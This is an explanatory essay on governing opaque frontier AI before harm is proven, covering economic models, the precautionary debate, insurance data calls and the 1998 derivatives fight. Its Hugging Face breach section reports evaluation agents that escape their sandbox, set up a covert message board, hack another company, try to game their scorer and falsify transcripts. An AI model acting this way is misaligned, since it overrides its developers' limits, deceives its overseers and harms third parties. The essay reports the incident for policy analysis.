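# Regulating opaque frontier AI systems before a harm becomes visible

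## What regulators cannot see in frontier AI

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write text, program computers and carry out long tasks on its own, so one model may underlie thousands of products. Few companies, called frontier developers, train such models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI; Mistral in France and several Chinese firms also compete.

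A law needs a more precise threshold than "at or near the highest capability", and the European Union based one on the amount of computation used in training. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the EU's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model belongs in the class with "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The European Commission can also decide to place a model in that class.

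A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. In the first stage of training, software adjusts the weights until the model predicts text and other data well. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the software rewards successful attempts, which makes the behaviour that produced them more likely. Staff run tests, called evaluations, during training. They may also connect the model to tools such as a web browser and leave it to work through a task alone. A model working this way is called an agent.

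A developer's own employees usually get a new model first, often before the public knows it exists. This use of a model inside the company is called internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the subject, is based on the premise that the most advanced future systems will be used first inside the companies that build them. Developers never release some models, and release others either as products that run on their own servers or as weights that anyone can download.

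*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) makes a good case that the public has an interest in a model before its release. A company that uses its best model to speed up its own research is shaping the products that everyone will have later, and it makes those choices without the outside criticism that a public release attracts.

### Three kinds of hiddenness

An AI system is opaque when people outside the company, and sometimes the company itself, cannot see its workings, uses or risks. "Opaque" covers three separate problems.

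The model itself is one thing regulators cannot see. Nobody programs a frontier model's behaviour line by line, so engineers cannot work out its abilities by inspecting its weights. They have to test it, but a test reveals only what it probes, and the model may recognise the test and behave differently. Many models write out their intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, but they produce far too much for staff to read it all. OpenAI began looking for one pattern of behaviour only after a break-in at another company (described below), when it went back over millions of records from its own training runs and evaluations. It found that during training its agents had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when the tools they were supposed to use did not work, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it.

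Outsiders also do not know a company's test results, its accidents or how it uses its own models. Kierans and colleagues describe developers' safety practices, testing procedures and internal governance as highly opaque, which leaves the checking of safety claims largely to the developers themselves or to evaluators working for them under contract. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* identifies a circular problem for regulators who want to change this. They need to know which internal systems exist and what they can do in order to oversee them, but only oversight could compel a company to tell them. Philipp Paech, in *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*, sees the same gap between banks and their supervisors before the 2008 crisis. He concludes that governments have to secure access to information in advance, through reporting duties and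 disclosure standards.

The last problem concerns effects that appear late or far from their cause. Nobody inside or outside the company has information about these effects. Paech gives an example from finance, where institutions that use identical models and data are likely to buy and sell together, which makes booms and crashes worse. An inspector could review one bank's use of a model and find nothing wrong. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) generalises the point to systems with many interacting parts, where the evidence that would justify intervention may arrive only when intervention is more expensive or less effective. The paper adds that the harms of delay often multiply, while the burdens of early precautions often only add up. This claim is about complex systems in general, and nobody has yet measured it for AI rules.

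Regulators need different remedies for different gaps in their knowledge. A reporting duty can reveal what a company already knows, but not an ability the company has not discovered. To find that, somebody has to test the model or watch it in use. Effects that have not happened yet cannot be reported or tested, so regulators can only make a judgement about them and revise it later.

### Fast spread and the Collingridge dilemma

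Frontier models also spread quickly. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can put a new version into an existing product overnight, and businesses that have built their own software on that model can switch just as fast. The developer can in principle withdraw the model at the same speed, but this gets harder as people reorganise their work around it. Paech warns that business practices become harder to change each year a gap in the rules stays open. He points to the EU's decision to exempt AI systems already in use before its postponed deadlines, which means that a longer postponement lets more systems escape the rules.

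No one can recall a model's weights once they are published. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can copy it, alter it and run it on private machines, where the developer cannot monitor it or switch it off. This can help defenders. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets, was investigating a break-in, and the safety filters of commercial models blocked its requests because the records contained attack commands. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines, so no sensitive data left the company. But attackers can also run open-weight models privately, and Hugging Face could not tell at the time whether the intruder was using one or a commercial model.

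David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in Britain, described the resulting dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). "When change is easy," he wrote, "the need for it cannot be foreseen". Once the need is plain, change "has become expensive, difficult and time consuming". Legal scholars often pair the Collingridge dilemma with the pacing problem, which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) defines as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change.

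*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless. He wanted societies to proceed by trial and error, in small, reversible steps, with technologies flexible enough to change as evidence came in. That approach can suit AI products that run on a developer's servers, but it is poorly suited to models whose weights have been published.

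Collingridge was writing about ignorance that everyone shares in a technology's early years. Frontier AI differs in one respect, because some of the ignorance is only the public's. The developer may already have the evidence, whether or not anyone there has understood it.

### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

OpenAI's agents carried out the break-in at Hugging Face. In a technical report published on 26 August 2026, OpenAI explains that it was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off certain safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran the agents in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. One of the two models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells in a version with more safeguards. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model trained for persistence and for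 collaboration between agents. A small number of employees used it, and OpenAI never intended to release it.

Signs had been appearing for weeks. In mid-May agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another on an internal software service, which became an improvised message board. By 26 May some had gained forbidden access to the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed both the access and the message board. Responders traced a monitoring alert on 27 June to agents in an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the software service had crashed, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and rebuilt it. When the cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or what the traffic between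 agents meant. By 8 July agents were back on the internet.

The breach lasted from 11 to 13 July. Agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, when its monitoring flagged an intrusion. Its staff shut the intruder out and told law enforcement, and on 16 July the company announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had attacked it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a new alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that had broken into parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure, but nobody connected them to the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a reconstruction based on a talk OpenAI gave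 at a security conference, describes how OpenAI made the connection almost by accident. It asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that its investigation had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

Even then, OpenAI did not have complete information about its own models. By 23 July staff had reported that every workload of the research model's family was shut down, but on 29 July the company found and shut down one more version. It also worked out afterwards that no model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents that could not solve their tasks had looked for ways to cheat.

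The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, carried it out with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The investigators counted roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

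METR's investigators had unusual but narrow access. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and looked mostly at a single week in July. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, although METR states that it removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the text notes it. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to give much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

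OpenAI's report describes agents that were trying to find or steal the answers to their test, while METR's concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, but OpenAI maintains that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two findings may concern different records, but outsiders have no way to check.

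A regulator would have seen none of this before 16 July. The main model was not in any product, and OpenAI had no legal duty to tell California, its home state, about the attack. *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, from the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, explains that the state's frontier AI law requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents only if they kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The law also excludes the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. KQED added that silence from other developers did not mean that nothing had happened to them. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta had both said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

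OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also claims that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company made this estimate in hindsight, and METR did not test it. If the estimate is right, the evidence existed in time, but the right people were not looking at it. OpenAI has since asked California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

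State authorities have had to investigate after the fact. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August, and California served one in September before suing OpenAI on 16 November. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" (Khaleej Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Four months after the breach, Bonta's office said the full scope remained unknown because OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions (L.A. Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

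### The regulator's tasks

A regulator or legislator who wants to learn of problems sooner, and be able to act on them, must first decide whether to intervene before anyone has proved harm. Earlier cases can inform that decision, such as the derivatives markets before 2008 and technologies that governments regulated early or late. The next step is to choose which companies to cover and what they must report. Reports may be wrong or incomplete, so someone has to check them through tests, audits or assessors who work inside the company. Checking achieves little unless an agency can delay, restrict or halt a model when the results are bad, and has the skill and independence to use those powers. A legislature must also pass the rules despite opposition from the industry and reluctance among officials.

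## Deciding whether to act before harm is proven

A regulator who has to decide before anyone has proved harm might impose a rule against a danger that was never real, or might wait while a real danger grows and act too late. No policy rules out both errors, so the decision depends on how likely each one is and how much harm it would do.

Companies spend money complying with a needless rule, but the larger loss is usually whatever people would have built or used without it. Even the prospect of a rule can have this effect. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites research by Galasso and Luo in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability law. Early rules can also become outdated and hard to remove, because legislators write them around the technology they know, and companies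 that have paid to comply have a reason to defend them against newer rivals. For example, if developers learn to get the same ability from less computation, a threshold based on computation will miss models it should cover.

Regulating late does the most damage when nobody can undo the harm, as with deaths, stolen data or published model weights. A late rule also faces more resistance, because by the time the evidence arrives, businesses have reorganised their work around the product, as Paech warned, and the company selling it has more money to oppose the rule.

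### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that an early rule (a legal duty that takes effect before anyone has observed the harm) costs 5, whether or not the danger is real. If the danger is real, the damage is 40 with the early rule and 210 if the regulator waits. If p is the probability that the danger is real, the expected cost is 5 + 40p for acting now and 210p for waiting. Acting now has the lower expected cost when p is above about 2.9%. At p = 5%, the regulator would therefore be right to impose the rule, even though there is a 95% chance that it is unnecessary.

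The regulator can also monitor the situation and decide later. Suppose monitoring costs 1 and detects a real danger in time with probability 0.6. The regulator then imposes the rule, which costs 5 and leaves 40 in damage, for a total of 45. If monitoring fails, the damage is 210. If p is the probability that the danger is real, the expected cost is 1 + (0.6 × 45 + 0.4 × 210)p, or 1 + 111p. Monitoring is the best choice for p between about 1.0% and 5.6%.

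Developers can shrink the range in which monitoring is the best choice by hiding what they know. If concealment cuts the chance of detection to 0.3, monitoring costs 1 + 160.5p and is best only when p is between about 2.0% and 3.3%. If the chance of detection falls below about 0.21, monitoring is never the best choice.

| Probability that the danger is real | Act now | Wait | Monitor, detection 0.6 | Monitor, detection 0.3 |
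|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.2 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 3% | 6.2 | 6.3 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 5% | 7.0 | 10.5 | 6.6 | 9.0 |
| 10% | 9.0 | 21.0 | 12.1 | 17.1 |

At 5%, a regulator should monitor if it expects good information and impose the rule at once if it expects concealment. Secrecy therefore strengthens the case for early regulation, as long as the regulator realises how little it sees.

The example leaves out false alarms. Suppose monitoring wrongly signals danger in a fifth of the cases where there is none, and the regulator then imposes a rule that costs 5. Monitoring now costs 2 + 110p, and it is the best option only when p is between 2.0% and about 4.3%. The example also treats the decision as a single choice, although a regulator can start with a light rule and tighten it. It doesn't account for who bears the costs and who benefits. It also treats a 1% chance of losing 10,000 as no worse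 than a certain loss of 100, and few people would accept that comparison if the larger loss meant the collapse of a banking system.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. If the rule costs 50 instead of 5, acting is better than waiting only when the probability of harm is above 29%. If the rule costs 5 but reduces the damage only from 210 to 200, the threshold is 50%. Much of the argument over early AI rules is about these numbers, even when neither side states any.

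### Two economic models of learning

The example used a fixed chance of detection. Economists have tried to model how a society learns whether a technology is dangerous, and the recommendations in two of their papers are nearly opposite.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, describe an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology leads to a disaster, every sector that uses it suffers damage, and some cannot switch back. The damage grows with the quality of the technology, because a more capable tool does more harm when people misuse it.

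As long as no disaster happens, people become more confident that none is coming. If μ is the current probability that the technology is of the disastrous kind, and λ is the rate at which the disaster would then arrive, μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). A sector should adopt the new technology once

αN − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − α)N/(ρ − gₙ)]

Here N and O are the quality of the new and the old technology, gₙ and gₒ are their growth rates, α measures how well the new one suits the sector, δ is the damage, η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future. The left side is the sector's gain from using the new technology now, and the right side is the chance of a disaster that traps the sector, multiplied by everything a trapped sector would lose. Sectors with little potential for damage meet this condition first, so adoption starts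 slowly and typically speeds up after years without a disaster.

Acemoglu and Lensman give an example with a 20% initial probability of disaster, an average wait of 20 years for the disaster if it is coming, and damages of one to five times a sector's output. Half of the sectors cannot switch back to the old technology. If the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one grows by 3.8%, it should take almost 60. Adoption should be slower for the more promising technology because the possible damage grows along with it, while a short delay takes little away from very large future gains. This result depends on large damages, and when the damage is smaller than the sector's output, faster growth justifies faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman stress that nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so the 40 and 60 years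 are not forecasts.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors, since a social media company could profit from AI-made disinformation that is disastrous for a democracy. A uniform tax would slow adoption without changing that order, but a temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors would change it. Acemoglu and Lensman show that if firms bear less than the full damage in every sector, some ban of this kind is always better than leaving firms alone.

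Gans changes one assumption, so that regulators in his model can discover a harm only if people use the technology, and wider use makes discovery more likely. If the technology is harmful and adoption reaches half its maximum in the first of the model's two periods, the regulator has a 50% chance of finding out before the second.

In an invented example, full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, a harmful technology also causes damage of 4 in each period, and both periods count equally. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the probability of harm, μ, is below 25%. But full adoption in the first period reveals whether the technology is harmful, so a regulator who can withdraw it can limit the damage to that period. The expected payoff is then (1 − 4μ) + (1 − μ), which is positive when μ is below 40%. At 30%, the regulator should accept an expected loss in the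 first period in exchange for that information.

This argument is weaker if nobody can withdraw the technology. In that case, an optimistic regulator should allow adoption more slowly than if there were nothing to learn. A pessimistic regulator may still want to allow some use, because good news would justify allowing more.

The two papers differ over how people learn of a harm, which can vary from one harm to another. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the information arrives with time, however few people use the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning". Under lab learning, people learn nothing from wider use, so there is no reason to hurry, and irreversibility is a reason to wait. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge, though, that early use might produce knowledge and could justify experiments in a few sectors.

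Lab learning can plausibly reveal some dangers from frontier models. OpenAI's research model had no public users when its agents broke into Hugging Face, and the behaviour behind the attack had already appeared in training. Gans is more convincing about harms that depend on how millions of people respond, such as effects on schooling, because no laboratory can reproduce those responses. Paech's example of banks that trade alike because they use the same model is another harm of this kind.

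Both papers assume that the regulator sees the warning as soon as it exists. In 2026 the warning stayed inside OpenAI, so regulators would have learned little from waiting or from wider use. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) start from this problem in *Robust Technology Regulation*. Laboratories often disagree with regulators about how far to develop a technology, so they have little incentive to report their beliefs truthfully. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy that performs best under the worst-case learning process, and arrive at a fixed tax on risky research combined with a hard limit on experimentation.

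Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose two stages instead. The regulator first decides whether a system can be released immediately or must go through a limited trial, then uses the trial's results to approve or withdraw it. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, also prefers small-scale experiments to a pause. Economists who disagree about the pace of adoption can therefore agree on limited trials, but the safety of a trial depends on its containment, and OpenAI's evaluation in July 2026 was also meant to be a contained experiment.

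### Precaution, permissionless innovation and resilience

Three schools of thought from outside economics have shaped the debate about acting early. One is the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental law. Its best-known version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. That version holds that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The main argument for applying the principle to AI is that nobody can recall published model weights, while a legislature can repeal a rule. *Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, makes the related argument that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should support radical efforts to keep the government's options open. It does not try to show that transformative AI is coming.

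The best-known objection to precaution comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that rules create risks of their own, so a principle that forbids risky action also forbids the rules. If a ban blocks an AI system that would have helped to find a new medicine, people may die as a result, and nobody will know who they were. Supporters of precaution can answer by limiting the principle to catastrophic or irreversible harms and to measures that are easy to reverse. This answer works only if governments do reverse them. A rule with an expiry date fits the argument better than a permanent one, though legislators can renew it out of habit.

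Adam Thierer, an American technology policy analyst, defends the opposite default in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He thinks governments should allow experiments with new technologies unless someone can make a compelling case that they will cause serious harm, and should deal with most problems after they appear. Courts can already apply the law on fraud, defective products and negligence. People cannot miss a product that nobody was allowed to build, so the losses from regulation attract less attention than accidents do. Thierer also relies on trial and error as a source of knowledge, an idea that Gans's model formalizes.

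Legal remedies after a harm assume that the victim can identify who caused it and that the company can afford to pay. But a catastrophe may bankrupt the developer, and the user of a downloaded model may be impossible to trace. Opacity is a more important difficulty here, because Thierer puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a technology, and in frontier AI the proof may be in the developer's records. A presumption in favour of innovation is easier to defend when developers have to disclose what they know. Thierer's strongest point, the case against requiring permission, still holds. Disclosure is a much smaller burden, so someone can consistently support a duty to disclose and oppose a duty to ask permission.

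In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly even when technology changes fast. Since they doubt that anyone can predict the dangers well, they want governments to reduce uncertainty and strengthen resilience. Stronger cyber defences, for example, help whether an attacker uses a frontier model, an older model or no model at all. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because such policies concentrate power and leave society exposed when a control fails.

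Resilience lowers the damage from waiting, which is 210 in the worked example. If better defences cut that to 100 and the other figures stay the same, an early rule is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is above 8.3%. Resilience is especially useful for opaque systems because a defender can prepare without knowing which company's model will cause the trouble. Hugging Face caught the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible, though only after they had got in. But preparation is slow, and some harms are too large to absorb. The argument for resilience is much stronger for cyberattacks, where a company can restore its servers, than for a pandemic.

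These positions partly overlap. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to collect evidence about AI's uses and failures, which amounts to the monitoring option. A supporter of precaution can back stronger defences, and a follower of Thierer can accept a rule once the case for it is compelling. Supporters of these positions still disagree about what a regulator should do while the evidence is limited.

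### The evidence dilemma

AI abilities can advance so quickly that policymakers have to weigh a risk before much scientific evidence exists. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which about a hundred experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared and make some measures impossible. The problem resembles Collingridge's dilemma but is sharper for AI because an ability can appear suddenly in a new model. To ease the dilemma, the report suggests early-warning systems, as well as frameworks that require certain safety measures once particular evidence of risk appears.

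Calls for "evidence-based" AI policy can mean that governments should use the best evidence available and try to get more, or that they should not regulate until the evidence meets a high standard. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues take the first view in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), and want policy to help produce evidence faster. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue against the second in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025).

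Casper and his co-authors argue that a high standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Researchers can more easily document harms that have happened before and are simple to measure, and companies choose which of their own findings to publish, so the evidence is a skewed sample of the dangers. They also point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation by demanding more evidence. They propose beginning with rules that produce evidence, and list 15 regulatory goals of this kind.

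The worked example supports part of their case. On those numbers, a rule is already better than waiting when p is 2.9%, but a legislature that insists on proof waits until p is close to 100%. A high standard of proof also benefits a company that can keep p looking low by withholding its test results. However, the tobacco precedent does not show that any particular AI danger is real, since honest sceptics also ask for evidence. And the argument for rules that produce evidence does not extend to restrictions. A ban on training needs a better-supported estimate of the harm than a duty to report test results does, because a ban is expensive and gives the regulator little information, while reporting is cheap and remains useful even if the danger turns out to be imaginary.

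### Putting a price on an unseen harm

Insurers usually estimate risks from past claims, but there are none for an AI catastrophe. Terrorism insurers faced a similar lack of data after the attacks of 11 September 2001. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that the US government copy its solution for terrorism. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which Congress created in 2002, requires certain insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses, and the government pays most of the losses above a threshold.

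Carpenter and colleagues are interested in the programme's annual data call. Treasury officials write a detailed scenario of an attack that has never happened, and insurers work out how much they would have to pay. Participation has been mandatory since 2017 for all but small insurers, and at least 90% of the relevant companies respond. The whole programme costs between $4 million and $7 million a year to run.

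The U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) gives the results of the 2026 scenario, which combined a physical attack on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, with a cyberattack on the cloud services that depend on them. The insurers' estimates total about $14.6 billion. The government would initially pay about $4.8 billion of that and later recover it through surcharges on policyholders. Cyber losses make up almost nine-tenths of the total, while property damage and injuries to workers account for only about $1.6 billion, so a regulator who focused on the physical damage would have prepared for the smaller part of the loss.

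These figures have limits that would matter more for AI. They cover only insured losses, and the Treasury did not ask about liability claims because insurers cannot reasonably project them. After an AI catastrophe, claims against the developer could be a large part of the losses. The exercise also estimates the size of a loss but not its probability, so in the worked example it would provide the 210 but not p.

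*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for estimating how often a catastrophe would occur and how much it would cost. The method divides catastrophes into those that people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. An agency writes a detailed scenario and gives it to a separate group of underwriters, who estimate its frequency and cost. The agency combines these estimates with data from real events, publishes the result and starts again with another scenario. Each round moves one more danger from the unimagined group to the imagined one.

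Expected loss is frequency multiplied by severity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that underwriters expect an event once in 200 years and put the loss at $60 billion. The expected loss is $300 million a year. An analyst who relies on history alone might notice the danger by chance, with a probability that *Dark Speculation* calls π. If π is 0.2, this analyst's average estimate is $60 million a year, which is $240 million too low. In general, the shortfall is (1 − π) times frequency times severity, summed over all the dangers the underwriters have priced. The method helps most in the early rounds, before other people begin to notice the same dangers.

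This calculation treats the underwriters' estimates as correct on average. *Dark Speculation* allows for random error, which makes the total less precise without pushing it up or down. Vivid scenarios could create a shared bias, which would be worse because repeating the exercise would not remove it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people often judge a detailed story to be more probable than a simpler one, although adding details can't make a story more probable. *Dark Speculation* recommends keeping the people who write the scenarios apart from those who price them. This may help, but nobody has tested the full procedure on AI.

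Sceptics also doubt that terrorism is a good model. An AI catastrophe could spread across countries and set off further disasters, and so be far larger than the events in the data calls. Carpenter and colleagues reply that insurers already know how to price many of the resulting losses, such as damage from a cyberattack. They add that terrorism itself looked uninsurable in late 2001. The comparison is encouraging, but terrorism insurance recovered with the help of a government promise to share extreme losses, so its recovery is weak evidence that the data call would work on its own.

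Carpenter and colleagues expect official disaster scenarios to reduce panic and needless rules rather than cause them, because underwriters have to put figures on each step and would mark down implausible stories. *Dark Speculation* also warns that analysts who have priced many imagined dangers may become complacent and underestimate the ones nobody has imagined.

Insurers could not price AI scenarios well without information from developers. If underwriters had been asked in June 2026 to estimate the chance that AI agents would escape from a test and attack another company, they would have found no public record of the warning signs at OpenAI.

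## How rules for derivatives were blocked before 2008

The most commonly cited warning against waiting for proof of harm comes from American finance. In 1998 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a small federal agency, asked whether the fast-growing derivatives market needed closer oversight. More powerful officials objected, and Congress stopped the agency from acting. Ten years later that market helped spread a financial crisis, although experts still disagree about how much it contributed.

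### Contracts that only two parties can see

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a share price or a bond. Some derivatives trade on exchanges, which publish prices. When two parties negotiate one privately, it is called an over-the-counter derivative.

Suppose Bank A owns a bond with a face value of $100 million and worries that the issuer will default. Bank B agrees to cover the loss in return for $1 million a year. This contract is a credit default swap. If the issuer defaults and the bond is then worth $40 million, Bank B owes Bank A $60 million. Until then, Bank B collects its fee and may set aside no money to cover the loss.

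Bank B can buy the same protection from Bank C for a slightly lower fee and keep the difference. Its two contracts cancel out as long as Bank C can pay. But if Bank C has sold protection on the same bond to nine other banks, a default will cost it $600 million. Each of its ten customers knows about only its own contract. Buyers don't have to own the bond, so the bets on it can add up to many times its value. A supervisor who inspects Bank A will find a well-protected bond. To discover the danger, someone would have to collect contracts from every firm and add up what Bank C would owe.

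On an exchange, a clearing house takes on the risk that one side of a trade will default. Brooksley Born, then chair of the CFTC, gave Congress an example in *Concerning the Over-the-Counter Derivatives Market* (1998). A company that wants to swap a variable interest rate for a fixed one can use standard contracts on an exchange, or it can negotiate a private swap that fits its loan exactly but bear the risk of default itself. Clearing houses protect themselves by demanding a deposit at the outset, called initial margin, and further payments as prices move.

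People usually measure this market by notional amount, the sum on which the parties calculate their payments ($100 million in the example). Notional amounts exaggerate the money at risk. In mid-1997 a trade association counted a notional $28.7 trillion in three common types of contract. The CFTC's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998) put the market value of those contracts at just over $860 billion, using a government estimate that market value was about 3% of notional.

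### Seventy-five questions

In 1993 the CFTC exempted many swaps from most of its rules, but not those that went through a clearing house. It kept its powers against fraud and manipulation but required no regular reports. Several large losses followed. Procter & Gamble lost more than $100 million on swaps it had bought from Bankers Trust, a New York bank, and sued in 1994. That December the CFTC issued an order against an affiliate of the bank in a case of fraud in the sale of swaps. In 1996 a federal judge ruled that Procter & Gamble's swaps were not securities and rejected its claims under the commodities law, and the two companies settled. Congress's auditors later found 360 substantial losses among users of derivatives, 58% of which involved concerns about dealers' sales practices.

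The Bankers Trust affair involved dealers misleading customers. By itself it was weak evidence of a danger to the whole financial system, but it suggested that large companies could not always protect themselves.

Born's agency, the CFTC, published its concept release on 7 May 1998. The agency asked 75 questions, including whether dealers should register, hold capital, keep records or report their positions, and whether clearing houses should be able to handle swaps. It also asked whether it should loosen its own rules, and whether the industry could supervise itself. It imposed no rule, left every existing exemption in force and promised that any new restriction would apply only to contracts made afterwards. One of the four commissioners, Barbara Holum, dissented because she thought some questions concerned kinds of regulation that might not suit a private market.

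The release also shows how little the CFTC knew. A group of large dealers voluntarily sent it quarterly reports listing each firm's 20 largest exposures without naming the other party. One member of the group did not take part. In the example above, such a report could show that Bank B had a large exposure, but not that ten banks were relying on Bank C.

### The case against asking

Opposition began before the release appeared. The Project On Government Oversight's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives* describes handwritten notes of a meeting of senior regulators in April 1998. According to the notes, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin said the financial community was "petrified" and warned that the Treasury would publicly deny the CFTC's jurisdiction if Born asked for comments. Federal Reserve Chairman Alan Greenspan feared that the business would move to London. Nobody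 knows who took the notes or whether they record the speakers' exact words.

On the day of the release, Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt (1998) expressed "grave concerns" about it in *Joint Statement*. Arthur Levitt chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the stock market. Within a month, the three asked Congress to bar the CFTC from making new rules on swaps while a committee studied the market.

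The opponents' best argument was about whether existing contracts could be enforced. American law required futures (standard contracts to buy or sell something at a later date) to trade on an exchange, and a future sold privately could be void. No one had settled whether swaps were futures. John Hawke, a Treasury under secretary, told Congress that regulators had deliberately left the question open for a decade. He explained that the CFTC could exempt most futures from the exchange requirement, but not those based on certain securities. If swaps were futures, some contracts linked to shares or to companies' creditworthiness would be illegal, and a firm that had lost money on one might refuse to pay. By asking how to regulate swaps, the CFTC seemed to imply that they were futures.

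The legal problem was real, but Congress could have solved it without stopping the inquiry, by declaring existing contracts enforceable and leaving the CFTC free to study the market. Born also pointed out that a group of regulators including the Treasury had told Congress in 1994 that the CFTC could always reconsider its exemptions and add conditions. So the three officials were disputing an authority that their own institutions had recently acknowledged.

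The evidence that business would move abroad was weaker. Lawrence Summers, Rubin's deputy, reported that dealers were withdrawing products from farm businesses and that a software company had chosen to work in Britain, but in *Testimony Before the Senate Committee on Agriculture, Nutrition, and Forestry* he called some of this evidence anecdotal. Born replied that nobody had given the CFTC any data on disruption and that her staff had looked for signs of it and found none. The threat was plausible, because two banks can sign a contract in any city. But in an email that the Project On Government Oversight found, a White House adviser, Sarah Rosen, pointed out that by the Treasury's reasoning the government could never discuss regulating any market, since the discussion might always frighten traders.

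In terms of the earlier worked example, opponents of the release claimed that monitoring was expensive. If just asking questions could disrupt a market worth trillions, the regulator should not ask them without strong evidence of danger. Summers therefore put the burden of proof on those who wanted more regulation and said there was no clear evidence that it was needed. Yet the CFTC had issued the release partly to get that evidence, and no agency was collecting the data on positions that might have provided it.

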